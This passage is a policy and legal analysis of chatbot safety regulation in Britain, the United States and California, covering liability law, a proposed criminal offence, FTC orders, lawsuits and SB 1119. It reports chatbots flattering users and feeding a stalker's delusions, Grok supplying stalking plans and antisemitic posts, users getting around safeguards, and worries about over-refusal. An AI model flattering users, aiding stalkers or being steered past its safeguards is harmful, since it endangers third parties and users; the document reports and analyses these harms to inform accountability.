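Someone injured by a faulty kettle can claim compensation from the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The claimant must show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness or have bought the kettle. A similar rule for chatbots would suit stalking victims, who are usually not the company's customers.

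According to McGlynn and colleagues, however, this law covers only physical products. When someone uses a chatbot in a browser, the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back text, so the user never receives an object. If a manufacturer put the same model in a talking toy, a court could treat a fault in the software as a defect in the toy. The same answer could therefore lead to a successful claim if it came from the toy, but not if it came from a web page.

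A British toy manufacturer has to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, but the rules that require this don't apply to the developer of a browser chatbot.

The European Union extended its product liability law to software after Brexit, so the change does not apply in Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, began looking at the problem in July 2025. McGlynn and colleagues recommend amending the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to cover software. Even then, a victim would have to link her injury to a conversation she may never have seen. For negligence claims, McGlynn and colleagues suggest moving the burden of proof to the company once the victim has met a lower standard.

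### When a failed safeguard made the tester a criminal

Developers who wanted to test for child sexual abuse images faced a different legal problem. In England and Wales, making such an image carries a prison sentence of up to ten years, and possessing one up to five. The law covers computer-made images that look like photographs, and courts interpret "making" widely. McGlynn and colleagues list a legitimate reason as a defence to possessing or distributing these images, but not to making them.

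Testers who asked a model for an illegal image might have committed a serious crime if the model produced one. Developers could test indirectly, for example by checking that their filters recognised descriptions of illegal images, but this was a poor substitute for testing the finished model. Child-protection groups, which know most about how offenders behave, faced the same risk. The law therefore encouraged developers to rely on reactive fixes, because responding to reports of illegal images was legally safer than testing before release whether their model would produce them.

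In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendment lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government also planned for experts to help design support for the testers and precautions against leaks.

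The scheme lets authorised testers look for these failures before release, but it doesn't require any developer to be tested. The law never stopped developers from testing whether their chatbots would help with stalking, so those who haven't done so can't use it as an excuse.

### The proposed offence of dangerous deployment

*Invisible No More*, the study by McGlynn and colleagues, includes a draft of a new criminal offence, which the researchers offer as a starting point for debate. A person or company would commit it by deploying a dangerous AI chatbot, and "deploy" would include creating, supplying or otherwise making one available. A chatbot would be dangerous if there was a substantial risk that it would generate any of the following:

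- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user
- sexual deepfakes of adults, extreme pornography or sexual images of children
- simulated sexual activity without consent or with a child under 13
- content that helps or encourages a user to commit a priority offence

The last item would cover help with stalking. A prosecutor would have to prove the substantial risk, but not that anyone had followed the chatbot's advice or that the company had wanted to help a stalker.

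The accused would have a defence if they had taken "all reasonable steps" to deal with the risk. A court could consider the company's tests before release, its policies and how it enforced them, its age checks, whether it released the chatbot in stages, and what it corrected afterwards. So reactive fixes would count, but a company that relied on them alone would have trouble explaining why it hadn't tested first.

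If such a law had applied to Grok, xAI could have pointed to its policy against stalking and its refusal tests. A prosecutor would have replied that the policy showed xAI had foreseen stalking, yet xAI left it out of its published test. Adding some stalking requests would have taken little effort. Because of the word "all", a long list of other precautions might not excuse leaving out an obvious and easy one.

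Under the draft, deployment continues for as long as the chatbot is available. A company that left its chatbot unchanged after journalists reported a dangerous answer would therefore find it harder to use the defence. The effect on open-weight models is less clear, because a developer could take down its own download page but not other people's copies.

An individual could go to prison for up to five years, and a company could face a fine. A victim of the content could also sue for damages or ask a court for an order against the company. This would particularly help someone whose stalker used a chatbot, since she could act without waiting for the police or Ofcom.

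### Objections to a criminal offence

Almost any popular chatbot could count as posing a "substantial risk". If a model answers one harmful request in a million and receives a billion requests of all kinds, it will probably help someone commit a crime. Nearly every case would then depend on the defence, and developers would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

McGlynn and colleagues have good reason to rely on the defence, because the company holds most of the evidence. Its models are secret, its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and its public statements may contain little detail. McGlynn and colleagues compare the offence with the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures. The government published guidance on those procedures and could do the same for testing chatbots.

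The comparison with bribery works less well for individuals, because only companies can commit the offence of failing to prevent bribery, whereas a chief executive or engineer could go to prison under the draft. McGlynn and colleagues reply that the criminal law already punishes people who endanger others without wishing them harm, such as dangerous drivers. But a dangerous driver controls the car, while an engineer may have worked on one filter and had no say in the release. The case for prosecuting companies is much stronger than the case for imprisoning their staff, unless the person had the authority to stop the release and ignored a clear warning.

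The draft's explanation also doesn't match its wording on the burden of proof. Under the explanation, the company has only an evidential burden, which means it must produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the clause itself requires the accused to "prove" the defence, which would normally mean showing that it is more likely than not to be true. The difference is serious because a conviction could lead to prison, but a small change to the wording would fix it.

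Fear of prosecution could also lead to over-refusal. A developer might decide that it is safest for a chatbot not to discuss phone tracking at all, even with victims. A court could find that reasonable steps didn't require such a blanket refusal, but the listed factors don't include the needs of legitimate users. Adding tests for over-refusal to the list would at least make it clear that developers were expected to consider those needs as well as misuse.

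Finally, the best-known chatbot companies are American, and prosecuting a foreign company or its executives could take years. Ofcom has a similar problem with fines, which Griffiths says are particularly hard to collect from foreign sites without assets in Britain. A criminal offence might still influence large companies with British offices and customers, but it would have much less effect on a small foreign companion app. It could therefore add to regulation but hardly replace it.

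### What MPs, peers and ministers would require

Other proposals would require companies to take specific steps before release, which is closer to how the law treats toys. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron and the Online Safety Act Network, which campaigns for stronger use of the Act, have proposed amendments to cover chatbots. Developers would have to assess risks before and after release, including risks to privacy and the security of personal information. Assessing privacy risks matters because revealing a private person's address can be dangerous even when it is legal.

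McGlynn and colleagues support these amendments but also want a separate AI Safety Act. It would require developers to assess violence against women specifically, publish their test results and, if necessary, withdraw a service until they had dealt with a known harm. A public research institute would red-team products before and after release.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, objects that large AI developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For refusal training and related tests, that is usually the developer, since a shop that adds a chatbot to its website cannot retrain the model.

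The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask AI companies in October whether tests before release should be compulsory, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The following month, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI safety law and recommended ways to fill them. The gaps include the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of legal powers to gain access to models and to restrict or stop a release.

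The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it relies on developers' cooperation and is not a regulator. If its testers judged a model unsafe, a developer that disagreed could release it anyway. Requiring developers to provide evidence of safety would not help much unless someone outside the company could check it and act on a bad result.

The committee is mainly concerned with the most advanced models and with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Whether its approach would lead to tests for stalking depends on which harms and risks society will accept. The lack of a definition of these is another of the ten gaps the committee lists. It also suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which could be broad enough to include stalking.

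The government's plan is narrower. On 8 December 2026 it opened a seven-week consultation on using a power in the Crime and Policing Act to extend the Online Safety Act. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The category could include chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Ministers are also considering targeted exemptions, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

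Companies would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content, and then reduce that risk. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists the same maximum fines as for existing services. The change would remove the odd distinction between Grok on X and Grok's own website, but it wouldn't by itself require a developer to prove that a chatbot was safe.

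| Proposal | What it would demand before release | If the company falls short | Would it cover stalking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory Ofcom guidance | Could include abusability testing | Ofcom could enforce it | Yes, for services under the Act |
| Dangerous deployment offence | No fixed test, but testing helps the defence | Prosecution or a victim's lawsuit | Yes, as a priority offence |
| Kidron amendments | A risk assessment that includes privacy | Ofcom could enforce it | Probably, including some lawful answers |
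| AI Safety Act | An assessment of violence against women, and outside red-teaming | Regulator's action or a victim's lawsuit | Yes |
| Commons committee | Safety evidence and independent checks | A power to restrict or stop the release | Depends on how the law defines harm |
| Government consultation | An assessment of illegal content; timing depends on the regulations | Ofcom fines | Probably, if the answer is illegal |

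The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The examples of illegal content it has publicised include child abuse images, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorism and encouragement of suicide, but not stalking. If the regulations apply the Act's full list of priority offences, companies will have to consider stalking too. They still would not have to consider whether a chatbot might lawfully encourage a man's obsession, because the proposed duties cover only illegal content.

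## The United States: what Congress, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission ask

British ministers are consulting on a duty to assess chatbots, but Congress has passed no general law requiring American developers to do so. American officials have instead questioned companies through letters and compulsory orders, and people who say chatbots harmed them have sued. The questions show what evidence officials think a developer should have, although only some officials can force a company to answer.

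### Questions to xAI about testing Grok

On 8 July 2025, four days after Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, the chatbot spent hours praising Hitler and promoting antisemitic conspiracy theories on X. Fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Musk on 21 July. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025), they blamed gaps in xAI's review process before release and asked five main questions:

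1. What does xAI do to reduce the risk that its models promote hate speech, including when it chooses training data?
2. Which safety tests does it complete before it updates Grok, and do any cover antisemitism or violence against Jews?
3. Did it follow a different process for the update of 14 May, after which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial?
4. Did it follow a different process for the update of 4 July?
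5. Were there signs of antisemitism before either update, and if so, why did xAI release it?

To answer the second question fully, xAI would have to list its tests by subject, with the number of requests, the results and the score that would have stopped an update. To answer the third and fourth, it would have to provide a dated record of every change. That record would have to include changes to Grok's standing instructions, because xAI had blamed the May episode on an "unauthorized modification".

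The fifth question is the hardest to answer well. If a tester had noticed a warning sign, xAI would have to explain who decided to go ahead anyway, as OpenAI did with its April update despite its testers' unease. If nobody had noticed one, xAI would have to show that its tests could have detected antisemitism.

Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the letter with Senator James Lankford, said at a hearing later that year that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions" (Office of Senator Rosen, *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*). The company did answer a separate letter from members of the House. Jewish Insider obtained the reply, in which xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". The day before the posts, a change to the code connecting Grok to X had accidentally reactivated old instructions to reflect the user's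 tone and not to worry about causing offence. Lim wrote that the model itself had not changed, and that xAI ran "extensive evaluations" before any update.

The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open the most important point, which is whether the code change went live without those evaluations or passed them. Tests of the model alone would have missed the fault, so checks before release have to cover changes to instructions and code as well as new models. Lim said xAI had deleted the old instructions and added tests before release.

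The House members had also complained that Grok gave instructions for breaking into an X user's house, apparently the same man whose sleeping hours Grok had estimated. The senators' letter did not mention the instructions. If xAI had responded by testing whether Grok would help someone harm a particular person, it might have found the stalking problem months before Futurism's reporters did.

Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, though committees can issue subpoenas. Members can also press the government about which AI it buys. xAI had won a $200 million Defense Department contract the week before the letter, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025). At the hearing, Rosen asked Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, to commit to keeping AI that promotes antisemitism out of federal agencies. Kratsios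 promised only to carry out the president's order that agencies buy truth-seeking and accurate models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to answer its questions. In September 2025 its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) said the orders were for a study of companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, with no specific law enforcement purpose. Each company had 45 days to file a report, and one of its officials had to swear to it.

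The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* uses an unusually broad definition of a companion. It includes any generative AI program that can simulate human conversation, for example by offering advice, emotional support or entertainment. This covers ChatGPT and Grok as well as Character.AI.

For a product's first version and every materially different update, the company must describe:

- which harms it looked for before release, and how it chose them
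- the measures and thresholds it used to judge whether the version met its standards
- the safeguards it considered, and why it rejected any of them
- the expertise of the people who assessed the version
- the job title of whoever approved the release

These questions cover the threshold, authority and record that a release gate needs. A company that had set no threshold would have to say so in a sworn report. The question about rejected safeguards may reveal more, because the answer could show that a company knew how to reduce a harm and chose not to.

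The FTC also asked how the company detects harm after release, how many complaints it receives each month, what it changed and how well the changes worked in tests. It requested documents about concerns employees had raised. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had cited reports that staff might have warned companies that they were releasing chatbots without doing enough to protect young users.

The order defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's answers or design, so the affected person does not have to be the user. A company that had tested whether its chatbot would help with stalking should therefore have included those tests in its response. The FTC will report confidential information only in aggregate or anonymously, so the public might learn that some companies had never run such a test, but not which ones.

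### The 2026 subpoenas

In October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported the demands for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC asked each company for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in a subpoena of more than 50 pages. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

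The marketing documents matter because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe when its own tests had found serious faults, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the results. This gives the FTC some influence over safety even where no law requires a test. But a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making the chatbot any safer.

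Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### Letters from the attorneys general

Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law in their states. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about flattering and "delusional" chatbot answers. By "delusional" they meant false or misleading, including when a chatbot pretends to be human. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), they cited reports linking such answers to deaths, psychosis and domestic violence.

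The officials drew their description of flattery largely from OpenAI's own account of the April update it withdrew. They could therefore quote the company's admission when they warned that companies might be breaking the law. As a result, other companies may decide it is safer to explain less.

The attorneys general listed 16 safeguards and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. They want developers to test for harmful flattery and publish the results before release. Developers should also accept independent audits that regulators can review, and let academics and campaign groups test models before release and publish their findings without needing permission. Companies should make named executives responsible for safety and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

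The list also includes reactive fixes. Companies should keep a public log of incidents, set response times (such as 24 hours for the most dangerous answers), and recall a chatbot if they cannot stop those answers. A recall would not work for open-weight models.

The letter sets no pass mark for the tests, which need only be "reasonable and appropriate". It asks companies to notify users exposed to a chatbot's harmful flattery, but doesn't ask them to notify people those users might harm.

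On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter about Grok's sexualised images. The previous August, Lim had called the antisemitic posts a bug. In a passage that CNHI quoted, the attorneys general wrote that Grok's ability to make intimate images without consent "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". They pointed out that xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it as a selling point.

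Wisconsin DOJ's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) lists four demands. The coalition wanted xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from making the images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. The last demand is a good example of safety by design because it gives some control to the person in the photograph, but it would not help a woman without an X account if someone else uploaded her picture.

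xAI had already introduced restrictions, and the attorneys general wanted assurances that these were effective and durable. It is hard to see how xAI could give a convincing assurance without test results, but the four demands do not mention any.

### The senators' letter on deepfakes

Ten days earlier, eight senators had written to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. Their nine requests, in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), concern policies, moderation and technical safeguards. The senators asked specifically about sexualised pictures that do not show nudity, many of which the EU's later ban does not cover. They also asked whether the companies notify the people depicted, who may have no other way of finding out.

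They acknowledged that users were getting around the safeguards but did not ask how well the safeguards worked. A company could therefore describe its filters accurately and at length without disclosing how often they failed.

The senators also asked the companies to preserve risk assessments, internal chat logs and product plans. This request could be more useful than the nine answers, because a regulator or court might later obtain the documents and see what staff knew before release.

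| Request | Tests before release | Results | Outside audit | Deadline | Power to compel an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress to xAI, July 2025 | Which tests precede an update | Any signs of antisemitism | Not requested | 11 August 2025 | None |
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Methods, thresholds and who approved release | Assessments and supporting documents | Details of any audit already done | 45 days after receipt | Yes |
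| Attorneys general to AI companies, December 2025 | Tests for harmful flattery and delusional answers | Publication before launch | Yes | 16 January 2026 | None from the letter, but states can investigate and sue |
| Senators to six companies, January 2026 | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | 29 January 2026 | None |
| Attorneys general to xAI, January 2026 | Not among the four demands | Assurances that safeguards work | Not among the four demands | None announced | None from the letter, but states can investigate and sue |
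| FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | Documents on safeguards | Documents on incidents | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

### What a design-defect lawsuit asks

In a design-defect claim, an injured person argues that a product was dangerous even though the company built it as intended. The central question is usually whether a reasonable safer design was available. For a chatbot, a safer design might have a better filter, a different training signal or a rule that ends certain conversations.

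California's version of the test is relatively favourable to the injured person. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury can consider how severe and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had, such as over-refusal in a chatbot. Alternatively, she can prove that the design was defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

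A careful developer would ask much the same questions in a risk assessment before release. If the developer tested a safer version but rejected it to keep users engaged, the injured person's lawyers could request the records and show them to the jury. A developer that never tested a safer version would have no such records, but would find it harder to prove that its design was worth the risk.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. American product law may therefore cover browser chatbots that British product law leaves out, although companies can object that a chatbot is a service or speech rather than a product. The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the design was defective.

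*Raine v. OpenAI*, in California, concerns Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 in April 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), FTC commissioner Mark Meador said ChatGPT had told Adam that he didn't "owe anyone" his survival. Adam's parents sued in August 2025, claiming that OpenAI had designed its GPT-4o model defectively and shortened safety testing to release it sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing in part that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. This argument is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and a developer can easily foresee that a distressed teenager might reword a question after a refusal.

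### A stalking victim sues OpenAI

In April 2026 a woman anonymously sued OpenAI in a California court over her former boyfriend's use of GPT-4o. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. According to the complaint, he could not have produced them so quickly or in such numbers without GPT-4o.

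With a safer design, the chatbot might have refused to write a psychological report about a named private person for a former partner. A psychologist might sometimes have a good reason to request a similar report, so OpenAI could argue that a broad refusal would do too much damage. OpenAI would have more trouble defending a chatbot that agreed with the man's delusions for months, since that has little value for legitimate users.

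The woman also says that OpenAI failed to act on at least three warnings about her ex-partner, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. The company's safety system had flagged him over "mass casualty weapons" and blocked his account, but an employee restored it. If this is true, the automated safeguard worked until a person reversed it. A better model might still have reduced the harm, but a stricter rule on restoring accounts might have done so too.

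Her case differs from *Raine* because she was not the person using the chatbot. The same is true of the victim in another suit. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and himself. As in Britain, the victim's side has to link the injury to conversations that she may never have seen, and that involved a user who also made his own decisions.

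### Whether the questions affect the next release

These letters and lawsuits can seem purely reactive, because most of the letters followed press reports and the officials asked mainly about the harm in the news. xAI's record supports this view. In August 2025 Lim promised House members "comprehensive pre-deployment safeguards". By the end of the year, Grok had given reporters home addresses and plans for stalking, and users were using it to undress strangers in images. Any tests xAI added after the antisemitic posts did not prevent this.

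But a letter about one release can affect a lawsuit about the next. A company that received the attorneys general's list in December 2025 would struggle to claim in 2027 that harm from flattery was unforeseeable. Companies can also learn from the FTC's orders which records the agency may want to see, and a company that expects to explain a missing threshold under oath has a reason to set one. Some officials continue to pursue AI companies after leaving office. Matthew Platkin, who helped lead the December letter as New Jersey's attorney general, was in private practice by April 2026 and suing OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

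These effects are likely to be strongest for harms that officials have named and for companies that expect someone to compel an answer. Stalking has had little attention on either count. Officials did not ask any developer, in the published letters and orders, how often its chatbot refuses to help a stalker. The woman's suit against OpenAI could do more than another letter, because a ruling in her favour would give every developer a financial reason to test for harm to people who never use its chatbot. Such a ruling would still come after the harm. California has also written a duty to assess risks before release into statute, but only for children's chatbots.

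## California: a risk assessment before a children's chatbot is released

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes 13 bills to protect children online, including SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The Legislature called SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. From July 2027, the law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a companion chatbot that they can use.

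### Which chatbots and companies the law covers

The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, uses the definition of a companion chatbot in SB 243, a 2025 California law. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker sells it for, so the law probably covers some general chatbots too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

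Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt. So are chatbots that employers provide only to their staff or colleges provide only for education.

Every other company that offers a companion chatbot in California must either determine its users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. A company that checks ages and keeps children out is exempt from nearly all the other duties, though it must publish a description of its checks. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated this exemption from most of the law.

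### What the assessment must contain

A company must do the assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A substantial modification is a new version or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". A change to the code around the model, like the one xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, could count even if the model itself stays the same. As in Europe and Britain, the company makes the initial judgement.

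The assessment covers four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of the chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- unlawful discrimination

The company must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm and describe its methods, including the research and public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must also describe any child-safety experts who helped it develop new tests.

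The word "any" is unfortunate, because a company that had barely tested for a harm could write a very short summary. The law also sets no pass mark. The company must take reasonable measures against each foreseeable risk to children that it identified, so a careless company that identifies fewer risks has less to do.

A chatbot released before July 2027 needs no assessment until its maker substantially changes it. A small app that its maker has stopped improving could therefore go unassessed, but the exemption hardly matters for ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates often.

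### The change from SB 243

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly sets requirements for what a company's chatbot must do. The company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users in crisis to a helpline. It must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could mistake it for a person. For users the company knew were minors, SB 243 also required a reminder every three hours to take a break and reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

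A company could meet these requirements without looking for any other harm. Adam's Law keeps the general rules on suicide protocols and disclosure but replaces the rules for minors. It adds the assessment and a much longer list of rules about behaviour. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct towards children, including romantic talk, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to harm others. A good assessment doesn't exempt a company from these rules.

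### An example: adding long-term memory

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue runs a companion chatbot that teenagers use. In 2030 it wants the chatbot to remember what they said weeks earlier. The law doesn't number the steps, but the company would probably take them in this order:

1. It decides whether memory is a substantial modification. It would be hard to argue otherwise, since the chatbot could now build on months of conversation.
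2. It evaluates the four harms with memory switched on. Single questions would reveal little, so testers might pose as teenagers over several weeks and see whether the chatbot keeps returning to an old grudge or an eating disorder.
3. It writes down the results, the methods and any outside experts it consulted.
4. It reduces the risks it found and documents the measures. For example, it might stop the chatbot from storing certain subjects.
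5. It sets the defaults. For a child under 16, memory must be off until a parent with a linked account turns it on. For those aged 16 and 17, the awkward wording seems to allow memory by default if effective controls stop it from weakening the chatbot's other safeguards.
6. If the assessment shows that memory increases the risk to children, it obtains an independent audit.
7. It updates its public child safety policy and releases the feature.

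The company never needs the state's permission, and the law has no explicit provision that blocks the release after a bad audit. If the company launched the feature in 2028, before its first audit was due, it could apparently skip step 6.

In a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, OpenAI (2026) argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. This is plausible for stalking. If a boy asks about the same girl every few days, a chatbot could notice the pattern only if it remembered his earlier questions. But it could also use what it remembers to feed his fixation, and only a test with memory switched on would show which happens more often.

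### What auditors, officials and the public see

An existing chatbot needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and a chatbot first released after that date needs one before release. Each then needs another audit every two years and before riskier modifications. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Nomi, the companion chatbot company with seven employees, would almost certainly be exempt.

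The auditor can see the documents needed to check compliance, and must report on how the company tested whether its safeguards worked. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed that bill too, and it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The version that should now apply therefore omits detailed rules on independence. It also doesn't require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

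The attorney general automatically receives only the company's summary of the audit, but can obtain the full report "for cause". The company may redact trade secrets from the full report, which stays confidential. The public gets a high-level summary and the child safety policy. The law doesn't require a company to publish the risk assessment, so parents comparing chatbots may never see how they performed in tests.

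Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. But the law doesn't specify how to count the children affected by a missing assessment, and a company could argue that the omission alone affected no children.

Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis protocols, default settings, harmful conduct or certain other safeguards. They can't sue under Adam's Law merely because the company skipped the assessment, so enforcing that duty is up to prosecutors.

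### How the bill changed during negotiation

In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He feared the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using such chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that year, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. But on 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, announced a joint ballot measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the proposal and the process, and the partners dropped it to pursue legislation instead.

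The bill then changed considerably between June and its final passage.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use | Before a new or substantially modified release |
| Memory | Off for all children unless a parent consents | Possible by default at 16 and 17, with controls |
| Audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general, who could share them with researchers | Every two years, with a summary to the attorney general |
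| Warning a linked parent | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of any covered harm | For an imminent threat of self-harm, unless the company offers direct access to a helpline |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; punitive damages no longer listed |
| Romantic talk with a child | Not listed | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

An amendment on 17 August added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor. The duty would have applied even to risks that the company's own assessment had missed. A later amendment removed the duty on 28 August, three days before the Assembly passed the bill, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). OpenAI's letter of support is also dated 28 August.

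The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI obtained the change. Forlini reports tense negotiations, but her source wouldn't say which points were disputed. OpenAI said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were "equally involved". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly tried to lobby Newsom, but Gizmodo could not establish what influence Altman had on the text.

Trade associations had asked for several of the changes in April. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026), writing for five associations, objected to annual assessments, punitive damages and giving audit reports to researchers. It also said the required assessments were so broad that companies would have to foresee and prevent every future harm. This objection overstated the requirement, since even the early bill asked only for reasonable measures, but the final wording is easier to follow.

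One of the Chamber's requests may have helped people who don't use chatbots. The early version of the bill protected a "user's" expectation of privacy. The Chamber wanted a firmer legal standard and suggested referring to privacy rights protected by law. Legislators adopted this wording, which doesn't mention users, so the bill could also protect a child whose classmate uses a chatbot to find her address.

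Child-safety groups also got some of what they wanted. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), at the University of San Diego, opposed the bill in April unless legislators amended it. By July it offered to support the bill if they added stronger protections, such as a ban on simulated intimacy. The final text restricts romantic talk and claims of a special relationship. Common Sense Media supported the bill, while Children Now and Encode supported it but wanted it stronger.

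In 2025, OpenAI argued that separate state laws would cause confusion. By August 2026, it supported assessments and audits in California. But in the company's statement of support, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) also hoped for improvements to "key provisions" during implementation.

Google's aims in the California talks are less clear. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that the company has helped shape chatbot bills in other states while seeking exemptions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that Google had intervened on at least three of six similar bills, which contained new liability protections for companies. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reports that critics of Colorado's law say Google's lobbyists wrote it.

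### Privacy and free speech

To find out which users are children, a company has to check adults too. An adult may not want to show a chatbot company their passport or face before asking about an illness or a violent husband, and a leak could connect those questions to the adult's name.

The legislators who wrote the bill reply that the age check can reveal very little. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, calls it a "privacy protective" signal. Under another California law, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the device then sends each app only the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), so the app doesn't need a name or a document.

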